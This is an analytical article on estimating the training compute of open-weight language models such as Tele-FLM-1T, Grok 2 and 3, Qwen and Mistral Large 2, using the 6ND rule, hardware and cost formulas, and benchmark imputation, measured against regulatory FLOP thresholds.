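Pangu Ultra probably doesn't belong in a list of open-weight models. When Huawei announced the model in April 2025, it promised access only to "our commercial customers". Huawei soon began releasing weights for other Pangu models. The first were a 7-billion-parameter model and the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*.

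The models' similar names make them easy to confuse. Huawei's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025) describes openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1, released in October 2025, as a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. It shares the word "Ultra" with the dense model but has a different architecture. openPangu-2.0-Pro, released in 2026, is also a mixture of experts. It has 505 billion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026).

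Huawei Cloud said in September 2025 that it was developing a closed-source Pangu model alongside the openPangu series, so the company does not release all of its models. It probably never released the 135-billion-parameter weights. There is no sign that it did, though a release on GitCode, Huawei's preferred hosting site, could have gone largely unnoticed outside China.

### Dense models below 1e25

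Apart from Pangu Ultra, the only dense open-weight models known from published token counts to be above 1e25 FLOP are Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B. Mistral's large dense models might be too, but Mistral doesn't publish token counts. The figures for the next models down in training compute come mostly from a table of open-weight models that Tramel compiled from developers' reports. The last column of the table below applies the 6ND rule to the parameter and token counts in the other two.

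| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8e24 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9e24 |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8e24 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3e24 |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2e24 |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.1e24 |

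Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closest to 1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 7.9e24 FLOP, slightly above the table's figure, probably because Epoch uses a less rounded parameter count. Alibaba describes the dataset as "up to 18 trillion tokens", so the true compute could be lower. Reaching 1e25 FLOP would have taken about 23 trillion tokens.

Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has 2.5 times as many parameters but used about half the compute, because it was trained on much less text. Its compute is well below the threshold.

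Alibaba's next generation, Qwen3, shows why dense models stopped getting closer to 1e26 FLOP. Alibaba doubled the training data to 36 trillion tokens, but the largest dense Qwen3 model has only 32 billion parameters, so training it took less compute than training its predecessor. Qwen3 32B was trained on more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with 1e26 FLOP would take about 520 trillion tokens, over fourteen times what Alibaba used.

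Tramel last updated the table on 13 February 2026, and its newest dense model of any size is OLMo 3 32B, from November 2025. A dense model released later could have exceeded Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, but that would have broken with the trend. If trained on as much text as Qwen3, such a model would need about 176 billion parameters.

One entry in Tramel's table, Falcon 3 10B, needs a separate calculation for each of two training stages. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters, and trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. Adding the compute for the two stages gives 7.1e23 FLOP. A single calculation from the table's 10 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens gives 9.6e23 FLOP, which is about a third too high because it assumes the model had 10 billion parameters throughout training.

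### Tele-FLM-1T

The same mistake can produce a far larger error. Tele-FLM-1T, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom's research institute TeleAI, is an open-weight dense model with 1,083.74 billion parameters. In a Hacker News discussion of Kimi K2, a commenter described Tele-FLM-1T as a trillion-parameter dense model trained on 15.7 trillion tokens. If that were true, the rule would give 9.4e25 FLOP for an even trillion parameters and 1.02e26 for the exact count. The latter would make Tele-FLM-1T the first dense open-weight model known to have passed 1e26.

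Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *52B to 1T* that they trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.7 billion tokens, so the 15.7 is correct but the unit is wrong. Because their budget was small, they did most of the training on a much smaller model and then enlarged it twice.

Enlarging a model normally risks destroying what it has learned. Li and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the output of every new part by a mask. They first set the mask to zero, so that the bigger model behaved exactly like the smaller one, then gradually raised it to one over the following steps. To add depth, they copied the existing layers that changed their input least. The model grew from 64 layers to 80 and then to 140.

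Because N changed along the way, the rule has to be applied to each stage:

| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52B | 52.85 billion | 2,003 billion | 6.4e23 |
| 102B | 102.3 billion | 300 billion | 1.8e23 |
| 1T | 1,083.74 billion | 15.7 billion | 1.0e23 |
| Total | | 2,318.7 billion | 9.2e23 |

The total is less than a hundredth of 1e26, and about 70% of it went into the smallest version of the model.

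Correcting the unit isn't enough to get the right compute figure. The model card, BAAI & TeleAI's *Tele-FLM-1T*, gives the correct token count for the whole training process, about 2.3 trillion. Multiplying that by the final parameter count, which is also correct, leads to an estimate of 1.5e25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and sixteen times too high. The card mentions the three training stages but doesn't say how many tokens were used in each.

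The developers' hardware was too slow for the commenter's version to be correct. They used 896 Nvidia A800s, a variant of the A100 for the Chinese market, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Even running continuously at that peak, the cluster would need almost twelve years to perform 1.02e26 FLOP, but the model card gives the training time as around two months.

Two months looks slightly too short even for the correct total, since it would require a utilisation of about 64%. The card's sentence probably comes from an earlier paper. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same chips and the same two months for the 52B stage alone, which implies a normal utilisation of 44%. At that rate, the two later stages would have taken about four more weeks.

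That earlier paper also lets us check the 2 trillion tokens of the first stage, which contribute most to the total. Li and colleagues list how much disk space each part of the training text takes up and how many times they used it, from 0.8 passes for books to 2.5 for encyclopedias and classical Chinese. In total, the model trained on about 7.4 terabytes of text. Their tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, produces 0.261 tokens per byte on average, which gives 1.94 trillion tokens, within about 3% of the reported number. The conversion depends heavily on the tokenizer, and Llama 2's would have cut the same text into over a third more tokens. The small test model with the large share of embeddings, mentioned above, also comes from this project. The team used it to find good training settings with little compute before starting the 52B run.

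Li and colleagues write that they lacked the resources for a full benchmark evaluation of the trillion-parameter model, or for a comparison with one trained at full size from the start. By the 6ND rule, they used less compute on all three stages combined than the Allen Institute used on OLMo 2, which has about 3% as many parameters.

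## Estimating compute from chips, time and money

xAI has never published how many tokens it used to train Grok 2 or Grok 3, so nobody outside the company can apply the 6ND rule to either model. What outsiders do have is press coverage of a very large computer, a few dates, and some remarks by Elon Musk. Epoch AI used these to estimate 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2 and 4.6e26 for Grok 3. Both figures depend on the hardware formula, which multiplies chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation.

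The documentation for Epoch AI's database applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). OpenAI didn't give the number format, so Epoch assumed 16-bit, which was usual for a large company in 2020. The V100's peak in that format is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

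OpenAI reported the chip type and chip time, so Epoch had to guess only the format and utilisation. For the Grok models, Epoch also had to infer the training time.

### Where outsiders find each input

The number of chips is often the easiest input to find, because large clusters are hard to hide and companies advertise them. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, online over the Labor Day weekend in early September 2024. Musk said it took 122 days to build.

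When a company doesn't say how many chips it used, analysts can start from a site's power supply. Epoch AI tracks data centres this way, using satellite images and permits. Converting power into a chip count is fairly rough. In a calculation for Grok 4, Epoch AI allows about 1.7 kilowatts per H100, of which the chip draws 0.7 and the rest goes to other equipment and cooling. The factors in its database documentation come to only 1.4 kilowatts. A 150-megawatt site would hold about 88,000 H100s by the first calculation and 109,000 by the second.

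Counting chips that did other work is a bigger risk. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's total computing capacity at 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, enough for roughly 350,000 H100s. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an estimate that final training runs used only a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

A similar mistake is easy to make with Grok 3. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that xAI trained it on about 200,000 chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, written after pre-training had finished, describes the expansion of Colossus to 200,000 chips as still to come. xAI may have used the extra chips for later stages of training, but assuming 200,000 throughout pre-training would double the compute estimate.

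Training time is harder to find, because developers rarely say when a run started. xAI could not have used all 100,000 chips before Colossus opened, although it could have started training on part of the cluster earlier. Junge notes in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* that pre-training ended in early January 2025, which leaves at most about 125 days on the full cluster. Counting up to the release on 17 February would give 168 days, a third too many.

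Chip makers publish peak speeds, but an outsider has to know which one applies. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so assuming the wrong format doubles or halves the estimate, all else equal. A developer that trains in 8-bit probably gains less than a factor of two, since some arithmetic usually stays in 16-bit and the chips spend more time waiting for data. The uncertainty can be even larger for older chips. In an example from Epoch's documentation, the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single V100, could differ by a factor of four depending on the number format and which of the chip's circuits did the work.

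Utilisation is almost always an assumption. Published figures mostly fit Epoch's usual range of 30–50%, but they cover only the time chips spend training. Meta's 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B drops to 35% when averaged over all the chip time on the model card. An outsider who multiplies by calendar days needs a figure averaged over all chip time, like the 35%. Utilisation also tends to fall as clusters grow, and Colossus had six times as many chips as Meta's run.

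### How the errors multiply for Grok 3

The low and high cases below are guesses at how far off the inputs could plausibly be if they were all wrong in the same direction. The low case allows for xAI starting late and bringing chips into use gradually.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in use, on average | 80,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 80 | 100 | 125 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
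| FLOP at the 16-bit peak | 1.6e26 | 3.4e26 | 5.3e26 |
| FLOP at the 8-bit peak | 3.3e26 | 6.8e26 | 1.1e27 |

Each input in the low case is at most 25% below its central value, but together they give a compute estimate less than half the central one. If training used 16-bit arithmetic, the high estimate is 3.3 times the low one. If the number format is unknown, the ratio rises to 6.5.

Epoch estimates that Grok 3 took 4.64e26 FLOP to train. According to the entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, the estimate is based on the training time on 100,000 H100s and on xAI's comparisons with earlier models. Epoch's calculation for Grok 4 suggests what it assumed about the hardware. Epoch scaled up from Grok 3 to get 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, so it presumably assumed fewer hours for Grok 3. Running for 246 million hours at the 16-bit peak would yield 8.8e26 FLOP,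 and 4.64e26 is 53% of that. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, the same hours would yield 3.5e26 FLOP. So unless Epoch changed its mind about the hours between the two estimates, it assumed either unusually high utilisation or at least some 8-bit arithmetic for Grok 3.

xAI's comparisons between models give a partly separate estimate of Grok 3's training compute. xAI said it trained Grok 2 with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and Grok 3 with around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Epoch estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, so Grok 3 should have taken at least 15 × 2.1e25 ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP.

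Both numbers in that multiplication are uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk put Grok 3's pre-training at 10 times Grok 2's compute, not 15. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article about the launch, gives "at least 10 times" for pre-training, and Junge's notes give 10 to 15 times without specifying which training that covers. The higher number may include post-training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute, and Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. Ten times the bottom of that interval is 8.2e25, so the comparisons alone can't show that Grok 3 passed 1e26.

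The hardware evidence is much stronger on whether Grok 3 passed 1e26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 100,000 H100s perform 1e26 FLOP in 29 days. To keep Grok 3 below that, xAI would have had to leave most of Colossus idle or use it for other work for most of the autumn, which would be very strange given what it said about the model. Grok 3 almost certainly passed 1e26 FLOP, though the estimate of its total compute could easily be off by a factor of two.

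### What xAI promised and what it released

As far as anyone can tell, xAI hasn't released Grok 3's weights.

Junge noted that when Grok 3 launched in February 2025, xAI planned to open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable. xAI opened Grok 2 that August, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported this as a commitment to release Grok 3 within six months, which would have meant by late February 2026. Earlier that month, Musk replied "Yes" when someone asked on X about making Grok 3 openly available. TechBriefly's article describes this reply as fulfilling the August pledge, but Musk had only promised the release again.

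xAI did open other things that year, which makes the record easy to misread. In January it released the code of the Grok-powered system that selects posts for users of X. In July, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, described, it released the code of its Grok Build programming tool, hours after a backlash over the tool uploading users' files to xAI's servers. Neither release included the weights of Grok 3. Later that month Daily News, summarising a Reddit discussion, reported that people could still use Grok 3 mainly through xAI's own services. That is a weak source, but there is no sign of a release since, and the large Grok model that xAI offers for download on its own pages is Grok 2.

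### Grok 2

According to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch's estimate of 2.96e25 FLOP for Grok 2 is based on xAI's comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok 3, rather than on Grok 2's own chip count or training time. Hardware evidence therefore informs the estimate only through Grok 3. Dividing Grok 3's 4.64e26 FLOP by 15 gives 3.1e25, which is close to Epoch's figure and above GPT-4's 2.1e25, as xAI's statement requires. Dividing by Musk's ratio of 10 gives 4.6e25.

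Musk also said in an interview, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk xAI's Grok 2 requires 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*, that training Grok 2 takes about 20,000 H100s. This allows a rough hardware check. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, that many chips would need 43 days to perform 2.96e25 FLOP. Runs of 20 days (1.4e25 FLOP), 43 days and 80 days (5.5e25 FLOP) are all believable, so the check rules out very little.

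The released weights provide better evidence. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 when he announced the release in August 2025, while xAI calls it Grok 2 on its download page and describes it as "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". The European Open Source AI Index found no paper and no information about hardware, but the files show the model's architecture, which is not dense.

kimjohn, in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a post on the model's discussion page, counted about 269.5 billion parameters, of which 115 billion are active. Each of the 64 layers has one block that processes every token and eight experts, two of which the router selects. The post gets one multiplication wrong, in the attention layers, but adding up the corrected parts gives the same totals to within about 0.1%. The total also fits the size of the download. At two bytes per parameter, the weights should take up 539 gigabytes,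 and xAI's page says approximately 500.

With the active parameters known, the 6ND rule can run backwards to give the number of tokens that Epoch's estimate implies:

2.96e25 ÷ (6 × 115e9) = 43 trillion tokens

Forty-three trillion tokens is a lot for a model from 2024. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 the following year. xAI could have reached 43 trillion by going through its data several times. The released weights may also come from a later version of Grok 2 that had more training than the one from August 2024.

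If xAI instead used 15 to 20 trillion tokens, as its competitors did at the time, Grok 2 took 1.0e25 to 1.4e25 FLOP. xAI's statement that this was more than GPT-4 would be true only if GPT-4's compute was in the lower part of Epoch's interval. Grok 3's compute would also fall, to at most 2.1e26 FLOP (15 times 1.4e25), near the low case in the table above. The files don't contradict Epoch's estimate, but they make a lower one more likely than it looked before the release. Even three times Epoch's estimate would leave Grok 2 below 1e26.

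### Are these estimates "high-precision"?

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP marks both Grok estimates as "high-precision", the same label it gives to Llama 3.1 405B. Its database marks all three as "Confident", meaning within a factor of 3. For other models, the two sets of labels don't line up:

| Model | Label in the list | Label in the database | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | High-precision | Confident | Published parameters and tokens |
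| Grok 3 | High-precision | Confident | Cluster, training time, xAI's comparisons |
| GLM-4 (0116) | High-precision | Likely | Published tokens, guessed parameters |
| Doubao-pro | High-precision | Speculative | Unconfirmed parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low-precision | Likely | Remarks about cost |
| GPT-4 | Low-precision | Speculative | Secondhand reports of chips and time |

Doubao-pro, a closed model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, shows the clearest mismatch between Epoch's "high-precision" label and the evidence behind an estimate. Epoch multiplied 500 billion parameters by 8.35 trillion tokens, but its notes mark both inputs as speculative. It derived the token count from a claim that ByteDance had trained on about a tenth of 500 terabytes of data. For GLM-4, the Chinese company Zhipu published the number of tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters is a guess.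 In these cases "high-precision" seems to describe the kind of calculation, parameters times tokens, rather than the quality of its inputs. Epoch doesn't apply the label consistently even in that sense, since it used the same calculation for Aramco's Metabrain and marked that estimate as low-precision.

Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Speculative", even though the interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP is narrow enough for "Confident", staying within a factor of 3 of the central estimate. Epoch uses "Speculative" for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported training times and hardware.

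The database's "Confident" label for Grok 3 is justified. Epoch's rules allow that label when only utilisation is missing. xAI has disclosed the cluster, and the dates limit the training time. The number format is also unknown, but every case in the table of Grok 3 estimates, including the 8-bit ones, falls within a factor of 3 of 4.64e26 FLOP, although the low case only just does.

The label is less justified for Grok 2. A factor of 3 around 2.96e25 gives a range from 1e25 to 9e25, which covers the lower figures suggested by the released files. But the estimate depends on an uncertain figure for Grok 3 and an uncertain ratio between the two models, and there is no published calculation for either that outsiders could check against a log or a token count. "Likely" would be a safer label. With either label, calling Grok 2 "high-precision" groups it with a model whose compute is known to within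 a few per cent.

### Working from money

When a developer hasn't said how many chips it used, a reported training cost can replace both the chip count and the time:

training cost ÷ price per chip-hour = chip-hours

The hardware formula then converts the chip-hours into FLOP.

If a developer spent $20 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, it got 10 million chip-hours, or 1.4e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision. At $4 an hour, the same budget buys half as many chip-hours, and the estimate drops to 7.1e24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 1e25.

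Epoch estimated that training the first Mistral Large took 1.1e25 FLOP, based on the reported cost of training and the price charged by Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. Mistral kept the model's weights closed, but the estimate is a clear example of the method. If Mistral used H100s in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, training would have taken 7.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $15 million at $2 an hour or $31 million at $4.

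An analyst using this method needs a price from the same year as the budget. Rahman and colleagues calculated that 1e23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. For Grok 4, Epoch assumes $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, and at $2, 1e23 FLOP costs about $140,000. Dividing an older budget by a newer, lower price overstates the compute. Ignoring a discount understates it, because a company that paid less than the list price got more chip time for its money.

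Rental prices can be a fair basis for estimating training costs even when a company owns its chips. Epoch calculated the cost of training Grok 4 once by multiplying the chip-hours by the rental price, and again by adding the electricity bill to a share of the chips' purchase price, based on how quickly they lose value. Both methods gave about $490 million.

The largest source of error is probably uncertainty about what the reported cost includes. Denain and Wu found that final training runs are a small part of research compute spending, so the estimate could be several times too high if the reported cost also covers experiments or failed runs. Executives also tend to give costs in round terms. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch estimated 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. A range that wide is easy to reach. Spending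 $30 million at $3 an hour, with 30% utilisation in 16-bit, gives 1.1e25 FLOP, while spending $60 million at $2 an hour, with 50% utilisation in 8-bit, gives ten times as much.

Any error in the estimate of 1.1e25 FLOP for Mistral Large also affects the estimate for its open-weight successor, Mistral Large 2, because Epoch based the second estimate partly on a guess about how much Mistral had scaled up from the first model. Epoch combined that guess with evidence about the training cluster and the new model's test scores.

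## Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 2 without a token count, a chip count or a cost, so outsiders can't complete either formula and have to estimate its compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI calls this method "imputation" and has used it mostly for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large 2 is the only open-weight model on Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP whose estimate uses benchmark scores.

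### From a score to a compute figure

Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model under study. The final estimate is the median across all the tests for which the model has a score, so that one unusual score doesn't decide the result.

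The curve is S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. A very small model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%, and no model can get more than 100%. One way to write such a curve is:

score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, g is the score from guessing, m is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives:

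x = m + ln((score − g) ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

On a hypothetical test with g = 0.25, m = 24 and k = 2, a score of 62.5% implies 1e24 FLOP, and a score two points lower or higher implies 8.8e23 or 1.1e24. A score of 95% implies 2.1e25 FLOP, but the same two-point change gives 1.4e25 or 3.9e25. Scores on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered therefore estimate their compute poorly, even if the curve is right.

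Epoch AI's general documentation adds the step of combining the imputed figure with anything known about the developer's computing resources. Epoch AI also warns researchers to leave imputed figures out of any analysis of how scores depend on compute. Such an analysis would partly reproduce the curve used to impute the figures.

### Choosing the reference models

A curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute of new ones, because developers have learned to get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models that scored at least as high as that curve predicts for their compute. The models whose compute it wanted to estimate, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were probably also more efficient than Llama 3.

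This removes much of the bias from older models, but the method still treats every remaining difference in efficiency as a difference in compute. If a developer has unusually good data, the method will overestimate its model's compute.

Epoch AI leaves out reasoning models, which reason at length before answering and so score higher without any change to their weights. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 when it answers directly and 139.1 when it can first use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. That gain of about 3 points is larger than the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ almost fivefold in training compute.

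### How far off the estimates are

To test the method, Epoch AI removed a model with known compute from the reference set, estimated its compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the known value.

| Model left out | True compute | Estimate | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
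| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

The last three rows seem to come from a harder version of the test, in which Epoch left out the whole Llama 3 family at once. Epoch doesn't name the three models' sizes, but their true compute matches that of the 8B, 70B and 405B models.

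The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2, so they are probably the whole test. This is a small sample, and it includes the 405B model twice. The two estimates for that model differ by a factor of 1.8, although its scores were presumably the same and only the reference models changed.

The method is least reliable near the European legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP, where precision matters most. Qwen2.5-72B and the 70B Llama model each took less than 1e25 FLOP to train, but their estimates are well above that. The method overestimated all four models with true compute between 1e24 and 1e25, so an estimate modestly above the threshold is weak evidence that a model crossed it. If errors of up to fivefold are normal, an estimate has to reach about 5e25 before the scores alone make a crossing fairly certain. Epoch's imputed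 figures for GPT-4o (3.8e25) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6e25) are below that.

The test can't show how well the method works near 1e26, because no model in it has a true figure above 3.8e25.

### Why newer models are harder

The relation between scores and compute has moved a long way since mid-2024. These figures are from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

| Model | Version released | Training compute | Index |
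|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0e24 | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 128.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 132.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4e24 | 136.2 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0e24 | 134.8 |

Kimi K2 used the same training compute as Qwen2-72B but, released thirteen months later, scores 9 points higher. It also beats Llama 3.1 405B by almost 7 points. A curve relating compute to score, fitted to models from mid-2024, would give an estimate of more than 3.8e25 FLOP for Kimi K2, at least twelve times the true figure.

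The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 are perhaps a cleaner example, since Epoch lists the same training compute for both. The updated version scored nearly 4 points higher, presumably because of better post-training, but estimating compute from its score would attribute that gain to additional pre-training.

Distillation also raises a model's scores beyond what its own compute would explain, and outsiders often can't tell when a developer has used it. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists Mistral Small 3.1 as a dependency of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3. Most estimates are made without such a statement, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training didn't involve a larger or more expensive model.

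Synthetic data (training text written by models) transfers ability in the same way. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B as part of a pipeline for producing it, so a smaller model trained on the output benefits somewhat from Nvidia's compute. Developers can also generate many exercises in the skills that benchmarks measure, such as mathematics and coding, and training on these raises scores on those tests faster than it raises general ability.

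Epoch AI had stopped using the method for some models by 2025. It didn't impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than those it had estimated this way, and algorithmic progress would make the result too high. Epoch's later table for the Capabilities Index gives no training compute for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which previously had imputed figures. The table also lowers the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6e25 to 2.7e25 FLOP. The estimate for Grok 3, which never depended on benchmark scores, falls from 4.6e26 to 3.5e26 FLOP, still far above 1e26.

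### Mistral Large 2

Mistral Large 2 came out on 24 July 2024, a day after Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral AI's product documentation page, *Mistral Large 2.0*, lists 123 billion parameters, all active, so the model is dense. Anyone can download the weights, but commercial users need a separate licence.

Epoch's database lists the training compute of Mistral Large 2 as 2.13e25 FLOP. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* describes this as a guess based on the cluster Mistral may have used, the likely increase in compute over the first Mistral Large, and the model's MMLU score.

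The new figure is 1.9 times Epoch's cost-based estimate for the first model, and a doubling between generations is unremarkable.

The hardware requirement is also plausible. If Mistral used H100s in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, it needed about 15 million chip-hours, which would cost $30 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 6,144 chips, the number Nvidia used for most of Nemotron-4 340B's training, would take about 100 days. This shows little more than that a company with that much money could have done the training run.

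The scores suggest a similar amount. In *Mistral Large 2*, Willison quotes Mistral's statement that the model "performs on par with" GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The leave-one-out test estimated Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at 2.6e25 FLOP, so a model with equal scores would get about the same estimate. But Mistral also said it had trained the model on "a very large proportion of code", and in Mistral's own tests the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on code and mathematics. Epoch used MMLU, which avoids most of that advantage but relies on one test instead of a median over many.

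These three kinds of evidence overlap somewhat. Epoch AI's documentation lists Mistral Large as an example of a reference model with "known" compute. If Epoch used it as a reference model here, the estimate from cost influenced both the curve and the comparison between generations.

Running the 6ND rule backwards, as for Grok 2, shows how much text the estimate implies:

2.1e25 ÷ (6 × 123e9) = 28 trillion tokens

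That is about 230 tokens per parameter, which was not unusual. Meta trained the 70B version of Llama 3.1 on over 210 tokens per parameter that same summer. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI infers that leading models also shrank by close to an order of magnitude after GPT-4, partly because demand for AI products surged.

The implied total of 28 trillion training tokens is harder to believe. Meta, with a much larger cluster, used 15.6 trillion for its flagship, and Alibaba used at most 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-72B later in the year. Mistral could have reached 28 trillion by repeating its best data several times, but 14 to 20 trillion would fit the practice of 2024 better. That range gives 1.0e25 to 1.5e25 FLOP, so Epoch's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

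Mistral Large 2 needed 13.6 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP. It probably crossed the threshold, but the margin is too uncertain to rely on. The database labels the compute estimate "Likely", which allows anything from 2.1e24 to 2.1e26 FLOP. Token counts narrow this range a lot. The bottom would mean under 3 trillion tokens, far too few for a model this good in 2024, and the top would mean 285 trillion. Even 1e26 FLOP would take about 136 trillion tokens, far more than anyone was using.

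Energy use depends on chip time, so Mistral's environmental report on the model offers an independent check on its training compute. The check is weak because, as Willison notes, the report combines training and inference (running the finished model for users) in one number. Together they account for 17.4 thousand tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 85.5% of the 20.4 thousand tonnes reported. Training with 2.1e25 FLOP would use about 21 gigawatt-hours if each H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts. Even if all 17.4 thousand tonnes came from training, that would be 0.83 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly what coal power emits. The reported emissions could easily include a run of this size, but also one several times smaller or larger.

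### Mistral Medium 3.5

Mistral Medium 3.5 is another dense model of a size that is rare among the open-weight releases of 2026. Mistral AI's launch announcement, *Remote agents in Vibe. Powered by Mistral Medium 3.5*, describes it as "a dense 128B model" that handles instruction-following, reasoning and coding with a single set of weights. The download page, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, uses the same description and lists a modified MIT licence, with exceptions for companies with large revenue. Neither page gives a token count or a compute figure.

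Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, so each trillion training tokens adds 7.7e23 FLOP. The table shows how much compute the model would have used if Mistral had trained it on as much text as some other developers used, and how much text it would have taken to reach the two thresholds and match the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Training tokens | Point of comparison | Compute for Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
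| 9 trillion | Nemotron-4 340B | 6.9e24 |
| 13 trillion | European threshold | 1.0e25 |
| 15.6 trillion | Llama 3.1 405B's token count | 1.2e25 |
| 36 trillion | Qwen3 | 2.8e25 |
| 49 trillion | Llama 3.1 405B's compute | 3.8e25 |
| 130 trillion | The 1e26 mark | 1.0e26 |

Medium 3.5 probably used more than 1e25 FLOP, which corresponds to 13 trillion training tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model from 2025 or 2026. Reaching 1e26 FLOP would have taken 130 trillion tokens, which is 1,000 per parameter and more than three and a half times as many as Qwen3 used. Developers do train small models at that ratio (Qwen3 32B's is even higher), but there is no sign that anyone has trained a model of this size on that much text.

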